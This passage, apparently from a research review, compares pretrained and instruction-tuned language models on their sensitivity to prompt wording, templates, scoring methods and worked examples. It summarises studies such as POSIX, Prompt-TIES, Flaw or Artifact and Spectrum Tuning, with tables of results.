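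The 50 open models tested scored between 1.27 and 1.75, close to the maximum of 2. However, the index gives small effects as much weight as large ones, so an interaction that moves only from 0.11 to −0.01 also contributes 2. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how unstable any of them is. Models with higher scores gave less consistent answers, so the index reflects behaviour, but it depends heavily on how models react to sentences with missing words, which users rarely send.

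### Opposite results for tuned models

Chatterjee and colleagues calculated POSIX for the pretrained and tuned versions of four models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca dataset. For each prompt, they made 20 versions with spelling errors in one to eight tokens, 20 with a different format and 20 paraphrases by GPT-3.5. The table shows POSIX before and after tuning. The last column is for sets that mix all three kinds of change.

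| Model | Spelling | Format | Paraphrase | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU** | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.083 → 0.082 | 1.120 → 0.809 | 0.160 → 0.135 | 0.821 → 0.444 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.086 → 0.087 | 1.106 → 1.048 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 0.641 → 0.650 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.065 → 0.105 | 1.222 → 1.464 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 0.672 → 0.886 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.197 → 0.527 | 1.672 → 1.499 | 0.189 → 0.831 | 1.134 → 1.413 |
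| **Alpaca** | | | | |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.146 → 0.246 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.271 → 0.500 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.123 → 0.184 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.239 → 0.357 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.180 → 0.195 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.295 → 0.272 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.355 → 0.646 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.281 → 0.633 | 0.448 → 0.620 |

On the mixed sets, sensitivity rose after tuning in six of eight cases, though one increase was tiny. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive.

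The pattern is clearer in the separate columns. Tuning raised the index in 14 of the 16 comparisons for spelling errors and paraphrases, but lowered it in six of the eight for formats. So in this study, tuning mostly made models more sensitive to changes in wording and less sensitive to changes in layout.

The increase for paraphrases was especially large on open-ended requests. A tuned model often begins by restating the request, so it may be reusing the words of each paraphrase. This would count as sensitivity under POSIX, even though a user might find the answers equally good. More extreme probabilities after tuning could also raise the index, which is measured in nats.

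Qin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Almost all the tuned models they tested had a lower IPS than their pretrained versions on both MMLU and ARC, a set of school science questions. They suggest that tuned models have learned what the fixed parts of a prompt are for and can respond mainly to the question.

The two studies partly agree. Qin and colleagues' main experiments changed only formatting, such as capital letters and separators, and POSIX also tended to fall after tuning for this kind of change. Mistral was a clear exception in the POSIX study, where its format sensitivity on MMLU rose from 1.222 to 1.464.

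But the kind of rewording can't explain the whole disagreement, because Qin and colleagues still found tuned models less sensitive when they repeated their test with paraphrases and reordered instructions on open-ended tasks. The rest probably comes from the indices. IPS measures how words in the question affect the log-odds of the right answer, while POSIX tracks the probability of the model's whole response. A tuned model could use the words of a question more consistently and still phrase its responses less consistently.

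Qin and colleagues also compared interactions of different sizes. Tuning mainly stabilised interactions among up to a third of the input words. Interactions among more than two thirds of the words were the least stable, and tuning hardly changed them. Larger models and models with worked examples in the prompt showed the same pattern.

### The effect of one worked example

Adding one solved question to the prompt often reduces sensitivity more than instruction tuning does. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this on MMLU with two pairs of models. The table shows POSIX without the solved question and then with it.

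| Kind of change | Llama-2-7B, pretrained | Llama-2-7B, tuned | Mistral-7B, pretrained | Mistral-7B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 0.083 → 0.026 | 0.082 → 0.048 | 0.065 → 0.042 | 0.105 → 0.087 |
| Format | 1.120 → 0.513 | 0.809 → 0.357 | 1.222 → 0.200 | 1.464 → 1.387 |
| Paraphrase | 0.160 → 0.035 | 0.135 → 0.064 | 0.108 → 0.046 | 0.126 → 0.085 |

Adding one example to the prompt lowered all 12 sensitivity figures, generally by more for the pretrained models. The pretrained version was less sensitive than the tuned one in three of the six comparisons without an example, and in five with one. A second and third example made little further difference, except that the tuned Mistral's format sensitivity fell to 1.101.

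Qin and colleagues found the same pattern with their own index. Adding examples reduced sensitivity in every model they tested, and for most models the first example had the largest effect. They think one example is enough to show the model what the task is, after which the layout affects its answers less.

This explanation fits the results for irrelevant prefixes, where pretrained models often failed because they did not treat the text as a question to answer. A comparison without examples in the prompt therefore partly measures how well each version recognises the task, and may make a pretrained model look more sensitive to rewording than it would be if the task were clear.

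### Changing the training loss

Published pairs of models differ in many ways, because developers use different data and several stages of training. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, ran a more controlled test by tuning pretrained models themselves. Conventional instruction tuning calculates the loss only on the response. They gave the prompt and the response separate weights, λₚ and λᵣ:

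loss = −[λₚ × Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λᵣ × Σ log P(response tokens)] / number of tokens with non-zero weight

Conventional tuning corresponds to λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. The researchers tried 35 combinations of weights on five pretrained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and three instruction datasets, producing 525 tuned models. They measured POSIX on reworded versions of 5,000 Alpaca requests.

Conventional tuning gave the lowest sensitivity for only 1 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. That count means little on its own, because there were 35 settings, and each would be expected to come first in fewer than one of the 15 by chance. Conventional tuning also often left a model more sensitive than its pretrained version, which matters more. This happened to Llama-3-8B on all three datasets.

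Reducing the weight on the response consistently reduced sensitivity. The researchers suspect that a high weight leads a model to memorise common patterns in responses. But a higher weight tended to give better results on tests of conversation quality, so they recommend a moderate one.

This is better evidence about tuning than a comparison of published models, because the starting model and data stay the same while the loss changes. But it only covers POSIX on open-ended requests, where published tuned models also do worst. The results might differ with multiple-choice questions or a measure of correctness.

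### Tuning for a single task

Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, compared the same models before and after training them to judge whether a passage answers a search query. Choi used the models' judgements to rank 100 passages per query and scored the rankings with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten. Choi computed this score for each of ten paraphrases of the instruction and defined sensitivity as the standard deviation of the ten scores.

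Each training run used 10,000 query-passage pairs and one fixed instruction, which was not one of the ten paraphrases. Choi repeated the experiment with a short instruction and with a longer one that defined relevance in detail.

| Model | Sensitivity before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction | Average score before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
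| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 | 0.375 | 0.524 | 0.502 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 | 0.638 | 0.724 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 | 0.710 | 0.741 | 0.729 |

Training reduced sensitivity by 67 to 71 per cent in the smallest model and by 54 to 57 per cent in the next smallest. Much of the reduction came from improving the worst results. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the score for the paraphrase that did worst before training rose from 0.20 to 0.48, while the score for the one that did best rose only from 0.48 to 0.54.

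In the 8-billion-parameter model, sensitivity fell with the short instruction and rose with the detailed one, but neither change was clear, since both confidence intervals include zero. The difference between the two instructions was statistically significant, at 0.0103, and had the same sign in all three training runs. Gemma-2-9B showed a smaller difference in the same direction, which could be chance, and Mistral-7B showed none. So training on one instruction can affect how well a model handles others, but the effect varies between models.

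Choi calls the starting models pretrained, but all of them were published versions that had already been instruction-tuned. These results therefore show what further training on one task adds, not how pretrained and instruction-tuned models differ. The largest model also had little room to improve, since its sensitivity was already only 0.0126.

### Why wording changes the probabilities

Liu and Chu looked for an explanation in the vectors that represent a prompt inside the network. Two wordings give slightly different vectors, **h**₀ and **h**₁, at each layer. If the difference is small, the first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in an answer's log-probability:

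log P(answer | **h**₁) − log P(answer | **h**₀) ≈ gradient · (**h**₁ − **h**₀)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute value of the product on the right is at most the length of the gradient times the distance between the vectors. If the gradient has length 0.1 and the vectors are 5 apart, the change is at most about 0.5 nats.

A network would be insensitive to wording if its layers moved the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning close together, or if its answer depended little on the difference between them. Liu and Chu found that the distance between these representations grows through the layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, it rises from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient measures how strongly the answer depends on the representation. It shrinks, but not enough to stop the upper limit on the change in the answer from rising. They contrast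 this with an image classifier, which moved images of the same class closer together over most of its layers.

This contrast is not fully convincing, because only the image classifier's vectors were scaled to length 1 before being compared. Vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the language models' vectors, with a distance of 70, cannot have been scaled this way. Some of the growth in distance may therefore come from the vectors getting longer, even if their directions stay similar.

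Two prompts give one final difference in log-probability, whichever layer the calculation starts from. A limit that rises at later layers is a looser limit on that same number, so it doesn't show that sensitivity builds up from layer to layer. The approximation is also least reliable when the vectors are far apart.

Liu and Chu got more direct evidence from an intervention. They ran a model on one wording, replaced its vector at a chosen layer with the vector from another wording, and let the network finish. They then measured how far the output still differed from the second wording's output. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference was 2.49 nats without the replacement. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through, and 0.73 at three quarters. The replacement reduced the difference in all 11 models they tested. This shows that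 the vectors carry the effect of wording, although a late replacement is bound to work well because few layers remain.

Their comparison of different changes only partly agrees with the POSIX results. Typing errors moved the vectors furthest in most cases, followed by changes to spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. A typing error can split a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a synonym leaves most tokens unchanged. But on POSIX, paraphrases usually had a larger effect than spelling errors, possibly because those paraphrases reworded the whole question.

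Liu and Chu also gave each model 500 questions per dataset in 12 templates (the fixed text around a question). They then calculated how much of the variation in the answer's logit came from the question and how much from the template. The template explained more of the variation in all but the two smallest GPT-2 models. This may partly reflect how the templates end. Some end with "Answer:", which is naturally followed by an option letter, while others end after the last option, where a new line would be just as natural.

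Liu and Chu studied 11 models, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and did not compare pretrained versions with tuned ones. Their analysis helps explain how wording can affect any transformer, but not why tuning would strengthen or weaken the effect.

### Training on varied prompts

If instruction tuning doesn't reliably reduce sensitivity to rewording, developers can train a model on several wordings of each task. FLAN, a large collection of tasks, presents each task in different templates. In the POSIX study, Chatterjee and colleagues tuned two pretrained models on FLAN alone, without any training on human preferences. On MMLU, the sensitivity index for format changes fell from 1.12 to 0.23 in Llama-2-7B and from 1.22 to 0.67 in Mistral-7B. Both tuned models were much less sensitive to format changes than the published chat versions.

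The benefit did not extend to spelling errors or paraphrases, for which the index rose in both models and on both sets of questions, though in one case only from 0.160 to 0.163. FLAN contains many multiple-choice questions in different layouts, so the models may have become less sensitive mainly to the kind of change they had seen in training.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* compares several ways to train on varied prompts. Sadrieh started from the pretrained versions of two Llama and two Qwen models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. He trained them on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. Each dataset had several human-written templates. The main score measured how much of the reference answer's wording appeared, in order, in the model's answer.

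Mixing the templates at random was one of the best ways to raise the average score, adding between 1.4 and 4.1 points over training with one template per dataset. Extra training could explain part of the gain, because each example appeared once per template, but Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gain in early tests. In the two small models, adding templates also made answers to individual questions vary less, and the first few additions helped most.

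However, random mixing did not make the models especially consistent, possibly because different wordings of the same example push the network's weights in different directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, training on five wordings of an example produced gradients with conflicting signs for 57 per cent of the weights, meaning that at least one wording would raise the weight and another would lower it. Random signs would conflict for 94 per cent of the weights, so there was less conflict than chance would predict. Averaging the gradients still reduced their size by about a fifth.

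Sadrieh designed Prompt-TIES to recover that loss. The method discards the smallest fifth of each wording's gradients. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining gradients and averages only those with the same sign as the sum. If three wordings give gradients of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the ordinary average is +0.1. The sum is positive, so Prompt-TIES drops the negative value and averages the other two to get +0.3.

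In the two small models, this method and a variant that discards gradients at random roughly halved the variance between wordings for individual questions. Accuracy fell somewhat in Llama-3.2-1B but improved in Qwen3-0.6B. The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and suspects that merging gradients one weight at a time doesn't work well with LoRA. The larger models also had much lower variance to begin with.

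Two other methods add a loss term that trains a model to treat different wordings alike. One penalises differences between the output distributions, and the other brings the internal vectors closer together. Neither was reliable on new tasks. Penalising output differences gave the best results of any method in Llama-3.1-8B but did worse than ordinary training with a single template in both Qwen models.

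Even with the better methods, the gap between scores on the best and worst templates was 34 per cent of the average score in Llama-3.1-8B and 57 per cent in Llama-3.2-1B. Sadrieh compared his tuned models only with each other, so his results don't show how much steadier they were than the pretrained models they started from. More consistent answers weren't always better. Sadrieh examined six questions on which random mixing had given especially unstable answers. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer to every wording of four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

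## How scoring and prompt format affect the comparison

A difference between a pretrained model and its tuned version can come from how the evaluator reads the answer. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions in two ways. In one, they prompted the model to give the right option. In the other, they used a separate model to turn each option into a statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and took the statement with the highest average log-probability per token as the tested model's answer.

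Tuning clearly raised accuracy on prompts but hardly changed accuracy on statements, so a researcher who used only statements would conclude that tuning does little. When Bondielli and colleagues instead scored the likelihood of each option after the original question and list of options, the results resembled those for prompting. The comparison therefore depends on whether the text asks the model to choose, as well as on whether the evaluator uses likelihoods.

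### Rigid scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. They scored the answers by conventional methods, such as likelihood scoring for multiple-choice questions and word overlap for questions about stories. They also had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one.

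With likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on the ARC-Challenge science questions ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Model rankings were also more consistent with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, using the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
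|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The correlations in the first four rows are rough because they are based on only four models, and swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. On MATH, the conventional program already recognised different ways of writing the same expression, so the judge made no difference.

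Using a judge for multiple-choice questions lets the model write its answer freely and also makes the scoring accept any wording. Two earlier papers suggest that the first change matters a good deal. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often disagree with what a tuned model goes on to write and depend more on the prompt's format. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found written answers more robust, except in a Mistral model whose first token usually matched its written answer.

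Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity is largely an artefact, but their check with human annotators only partly supports this. The annotators marked answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. On 73 per cent of the questions, the model was always right or always wrong. On the other 27 per cent, whether the answer was right depended on the template, and on GPQA Diamond this share was 48 per cent. Better scoring makes average accuracy look much more stable, but many individual answers still depend on the wording.

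All seven models were tuned, so the study doesn't measure how much the scoring method distorts comparisons with pretrained models. A judge can give credit to a tuned model that answers in a full sentence, but when a pretrained model continues the question with another question, there is no answer to credit.

### Different scores for valid answers

The scoring method can matter even when the model nearly always uses the required format. Choi tested Qwen3-8B, an instruction-tuned model, on deciding whether products were relevant to a shopper's search, using ten wordings of the instruction. Choi trained the model further on this task with one of two instructions. In free generation, the model wrote "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". In forced choice, Choi compared the probabilities of the two complete labels. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across wordings, in percentage points.

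| Scoring | Before further training | After, first instruction | After, second instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 1.21 | 1.41 | 1.71 |
| Forced choice | 1.36 | 1.19 | 1.38 |

With free generation, the further training appeared to make the model more sensitive to wording, while with forced choice, sensitivity barely changed or fell slightly. Average accuracy rose by one to two points with either method. Over 99.8 per cent of the written outputs were valid labels, so formatting errors can't explain the difference in sensitivity between the methods. However, the changes in sensitivity are at most half a percentage point, and Choi reports no significance test for them.

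A near-tie between two answers could make greedy decoding and forced choice disagree. Suppose "Irrelevant" consists of two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.51 and the second 0.95, while "Relevant" is a single token with a probability of 0.49. Greedy decoding picks the more likely first token and goes on to produce "Irrelevant". Forced choice multiplies 0.51 by 0.95, which gives about 0.48, and selects "Relevant" because 0.49 is higher.

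### Confidence and log-ratios

Measures based on log-probabilities have a further problem, which follows from the arithmetic of softmax. The log-odds of answer A against answer B are the difference between their logits, *z*(A) − *z*(B). A prefix changes the logits to *z*′(A) and *z*′(B), so it shifts the log-odds by

[*z*′(A) − *z*′(B)] − [*z*(A) − *z*(B)]

If tuning did nothing except double every logit, each term above would double, and so would the shift. But doubling doesn't change the order of the logits, so tuning wouldn't change the top answer to any prompt, with or without the prefix. The tuned model would look twice as sensitive although only its confidence had changed. The table shows this for a question with two possible answers.

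| | Original logits | Doubled logits |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin's lead over Munich | 1.0 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| Berlin's probability | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0.88 → 0.73 |
| Shift in log-odds | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Change in Munich's log-probability | +0.34 nats | +0.81 nats |
| KL divergence from the bare question | 0.028 nats | 0.083 nats |

Doubling the logits can also lower some measures of sensitivity. If the prefix reduced Berlin's lead from 5 to 4.5, doubling the logits would lower the KL divergence from 0.0012 to 0.00005 nats, because Berlin would be almost certain with or without the prefix. The shift in log-odds would still double. Greater confidence can therefore raise or lower a sensitivity score, depending on the measure and the model's initial confidence.

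Instruction tuning does much more than rescale logits, but it does tend to make models overconfident. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six pairs of models on MMLU. They grouped the answer options by the probability the model gave them and compared each group's average probability with the share of its options that were correct. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for the pretrained models. For the tuned models, it was about 19 points with the same plain text and 22 with the chat template.

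*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) reports a case close to the doubling example. Li gave models 5,120 pairs of responses, one better than the other, and compared the average log-probability per token that the models assigned to each response. Adding the chat template to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the average margin in favour of the better response from 0.35 to 0.69 nats, but the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose only from 77.1 to 77.8 per cent.

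One remedy is to fit a temperature for each version of the model on a separate set of questions, so that its confidence matches its accuracy, before measuring the prefix's effect. Reporting how often the top answer changes would also help, because rescaling the logits can't affect that number. Both steps matter for indices such as POSIX.

### Prompts that don't state the task

Many studies of prompt sensitivity use short prompts that don't tell the model what to do. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue that these prompts cause much of the sensitivity that researchers attribute to models. They tested pretrained and tuned versions of three Llama models with ten minimal prompts and ten that stated the task and the possible labels. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on two of the three tasks,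 with the standard deviation across prompts in brackets.

| Task and scoring | Pretrained, minimal | Pretrained, task stated | Tuned, minimal | Tuned, task stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, likelihood | 43.6 (14.4) | 57.0 (0.6) | 51.2 (20.7) | 68.9 (0.7) |
| MMLU, written answer | 16.7 (10.9) | 38.4 (6.1) | 39.2 (16.5) | 52.4 (10.7) |
| Film reviews, likelihood | 69.2 (7.3) | 85.4 (4.3) | 84.8 (4.0) | 93.1 (0.5) |
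| Film reviews, written answer | 4.1 (3.6) | 72.7 (21.3) | 14.2 (15.4) | 91.3 (1.3) |

With minimal prompts and likelihood scoring, the tuned model looks more sensitive than the pretrained one on MMLU. When the prompts state the task, both models' standard deviations fall below one point and the difference almost disappears. For written answers about film reviews, the tuned model varies more with minimal prompts, but the pretrained model varies far more when the prompts state the task. The pretrained model almost never gave a valid correct answer with minimal prompts, so its low standard deviation there doesn't show that it is robust.

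Minimal prompts should be hardest for pretrained models, which must infer the task from the text alone. A film review without an instruction could continue in many ways, and the models often wrote more about the film. Tuning at least trains a model to treat the prompt as a request and respond to it, though the table shows that this often isn't enough.

Likelihood scoring always returns one of the labels, so it hides cases where the model would hardly ever have written any of them. On a news classification task with minimal prompts, pretrained Llama-3.1-8B gave the four labels average probabilities between 0.00005 and 0.00025. Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors. Classifiers using the middle layers could usually recover the right label almost as well with minimal prompts as with fuller ones, so the models had largely processed the text correctly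 but failed to produce the label.

Stating the task didn't always help, and it lowered likelihood-scored accuracy on the news task in all three pretrained models. Adding two worked examples per label to the minimal prompts helped more consistently. On MMLU, it reduced the standard deviation from 14.4 to 1.6 points for the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 20.7 to 2.4 for the tuned version. On film reviews, however, the examples raised the pretrained version's standard deviation from 7 to 20 points, while lowering the tuned version's from 4 to 0.4.

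### Arithmetic with and without worked examples

A large advantage for one version can also disappear when the prompt includes examples. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of a model's 20 attempts was correct. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved, for five of the pairs.

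| Model | No examples, pretrained | No examples, tuned | Eight examples, pretrained | Eight examples, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 | 67.9 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 | 69.9 | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without examples, the pretrained version did better in seven of the eight pairs, by as much as 32.67 points in Llama3-70B. With eight examples, that gap shrank to 3.86 points, and each version led in four pairs. The tuned Llama3-70B can evidently do the arithmetic, since it solved 91.5 per cent of the problems when given examples.

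Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuning makes models depend more on examples, but they sampled answers from the two versions differently. For pretrained models, they started each of the 20 attempts with a different likely first token, which produces varied answers. For tuned models, they sampled at a temperature of 0.05, which makes the attempts nearly identical. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem, 20 independent attempts will include a correct one 98.8 per cent of the time, while 20 copies of the same attempt will succeed 20 per cent of the time.

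Tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into JSON, a structured data format, and a program repaired malformed outputs. Pretrained models could write freely, and a small language model extracted their answers. The eight examples may therefore have helped tuned models partly by showing them how to format an answer.

The choice of grading program also changed the result on a harder set of mathematics problems. The pretrained Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points higher than the tuned version with one program, but only 0.8 points higher with another.

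### The chat template

Researchers often give a pretrained model plain text and its tuned version a chat template, so the comparison combines the effects of training and format. Adding a third condition, the tuned model with plain text, separates them:

total difference = (tuned, plain − pretrained, plain) + (tuned, template − tuned, plain)

The two parts can have opposite signs. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) used this design with eight pairs of models and prompts that invited them to talk about themselves. The table shows how often the models gave a disclaimer, such as "I'm just an AI", or claimed feelings or experiences.

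| Response contains | Pretrained, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim to feelings or experiences | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The tuned models claimed to have feelings more often than the pretrained models when both received plain text, but the template almost eliminated these claims. Comparing only the first and last columns would therefore wrongly suggest that tuning itself makes them rarer. Comparisons of sensitivity to a prefix could mislead in the same way.

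The template's effect also depends on the scoring method. In Pecher and colleagues' study, adding the template to prompts that stated the task raised the tuned Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 52 to 67 per cent for written answers, but lowered it from 69 to 64 per cent for likelihood scoring. In one extreme case, the tuned Llama-2-13B did no better than guessing with the template and likelihood scoring, yet its measured sensitivity was zero because its accuracy on each task was the same for all ten prompts.

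Prompting both versions in plain text removes the difference in format. *LLM DNA* (2025), which infers how models are related from their responses, recommends this as the fairer comparison. Plain text doesn't necessarily put tuned models at a disadvantage, since *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that chat templates lowered accuracy on mathematics problems in all six models it tested. But people normally use tuned models with the template, so plain-text results may not describe the behaviour users see.

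Using the chat template for both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions is riskier. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made the pretrained Qwen3-1.7B produce gibberish. But *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found that two larger pretrained Qwen2.5 models had their best overall accuracy with a chat template.

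Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that one of those two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did best without a template. Its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 38.2 per cent with the bare question, 26.5 with a Qwen template, 23.8 with four worked examples and 0.0 with a template that describes a conversation and asks for reasoning in marked sections. They suspect that the developers included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data. If so, a model labelled "pretrained" may already have had some of the training whose effect the comparison is meant to isolate.

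### Controls for a fair comparison

A fair test of prefixes needs at least three conditions: the pretrained model with plain text, the tuned version of the same model with the same plain text, and the tuned version with its chat template. When the template is used, the prefix and question should stay together in the user's turn, because moving the prefix to the system turn would change its role as well as its format.

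Each condition also needs its own baseline without the prefix. The quantity to compare is then the change caused by the prefix:

(tuned with prefix − tuned without) − (pretrained with prefix − pretrained without)

This removes any constant advantage of one version, but it can still mislead when a version's accuracy is already so low that it can hardly fall. Researchers should therefore state the task in the prompts, run them with and without worked examples, and check that both versions can answer the bare questions before measuring how much a prefix changes the answers.

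The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions should be tested with the same decoding method, number of attempts, output format and grader. It would be best to score complete answers by likelihood and also have a judge grade freely written ones, counting wrong answers and non-answers separately. If the two scoring methods give different answers about which version is more sensitive to context, the result depends on the scoring and doesn't support a general claim about instruction tuning.

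Comparisons based on log-probabilities need to adjust for the model's confidence and report the share of questions on which the top answer changes. They also need several wordings of each prompt, because a single wording might happen to favour the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model. Testing one question and one prefix with ten wordings under three conditions, each with its own baseline prompt, takes 60 prompts before adding worked examples or a second scoring method.

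## How instruction tuning changes the response to useful context

A model that ignores irrelevant text may also ignore text it should use. If a user pastes in three of her emails and asks for a fourth in the same style, the examples should greatly change the model's answer distribution. A model that hardly responds to context would look robust in a test with irrelevant prefixes, but it would fail to match her style.

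Useful context can draw out what the model already knows or give it new information. Worked examples before an arithmetic problem mostly draw out existing knowledge, because they show the model which of its skills to use. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, call this capability elicitation. The emails contain information the model couldn't have had, and to use it the model has to depart from its usual way of writing. The paper calls this ability in-context steerability. A steerable model starts with expectations about many possible writers and revises them as far as the evidence justifies, much as in the Bayesian account of context. Instruction tuning mostly preserves or improves capability elicitation, but it often weakens steerability.

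### Examples with reversed labels

Wei and colleagues (2023) reported an early sign of this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*. They showed models examples of a classification task with the labels reversed, so that a positive film review was labelled "negative", and then asked for the label of a new text. They marked the answers against the true labels. A model that ignored the reversal would keep its usual accuracy, one that guessed would score 50 per cent, and one that followed the examples perfectly would score zero.

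"Larger language models do in-context learning differently" compared three sizes of Google's pretrained model PaLM, from 8 to 540 billion parameters, with Flan-PaLM, the same models tuned on tasks phrased as instructions. Each prompt had 16 examples per label. When all the example labels were reversed, PaLM often followed them, and its accuracy against the correct labels fell as low as 31 per cent. The Flan-PaLM models followed the reversed labels no better than chance.

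The result changed when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar". The smallest Flan-PaLM then beat the smallest PaLM by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-parameter PaLM. So tuning had made the models better at learning from examples, but only when the labels had no meaning of their own to interfere.

These findings fit together if the evidence from the examples adds to what the model already expects:

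log-odds of the examples' label = log-odds from the label's meaning + log-odds from the examples

Suppose tuning strengthens both terms, but the first one more. With invented numbers, the log-odds and the resulting probability of following the examples are:

| Labels | Pretrained | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | −2 + 3 = 1 (73%) | −6 + 4 = −2 (12%) |
| foo and bar | 0 + 3 = 3 (95%) | 0 + 4 = 4 (98%) |

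Wei and colleagues reached essentially the same conclusion, though from a single family of models. Their results for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which belongs to a family trained to follow instructions, suggest that the loss isn't universal. When they reversed the labels, its accuracy fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, so it followed the reversed labels more readily than any PaLM model did. They left OpenAI's models out of the comparison because they couldn't tell whether tuning was the only difference between those models.

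The training data also matters. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels, so the models must work out the task from the examples. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels, although the training data contained none. On some datasets, the symbol-tuned models followed reversed labels much more often than chance, which the instruction-tuned models did not do on any dataset.

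### Predicting one person's answers

Reversed labels are an artificial test, since few users want a good review called negative. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 tasks in which steering has an obvious use. In many of them, the prompt contains several of one person's answers, for example to the World Values Survey, and the model has to predict the next one.

The experiments covered the pretrained and tuned versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The reported results for the tuned versions use whichever format worked best out of plain text and two chat-style prompts, so an unsuitable prompt format is unlikely to explain poor results.

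Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 comparisons, raised it in 7, and made no significant difference in 33. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot response a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. On eight benchmarks of general capability, tuning raised accuracy in eight comparisons and lowered it in two.

Accuracy sometimes fell only slightly even when the probabilities became much worse. The table shows results on the World Values Survey before and after tuning. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer the person gave, and the calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

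| Model | Accuracy | Loss, in nats | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

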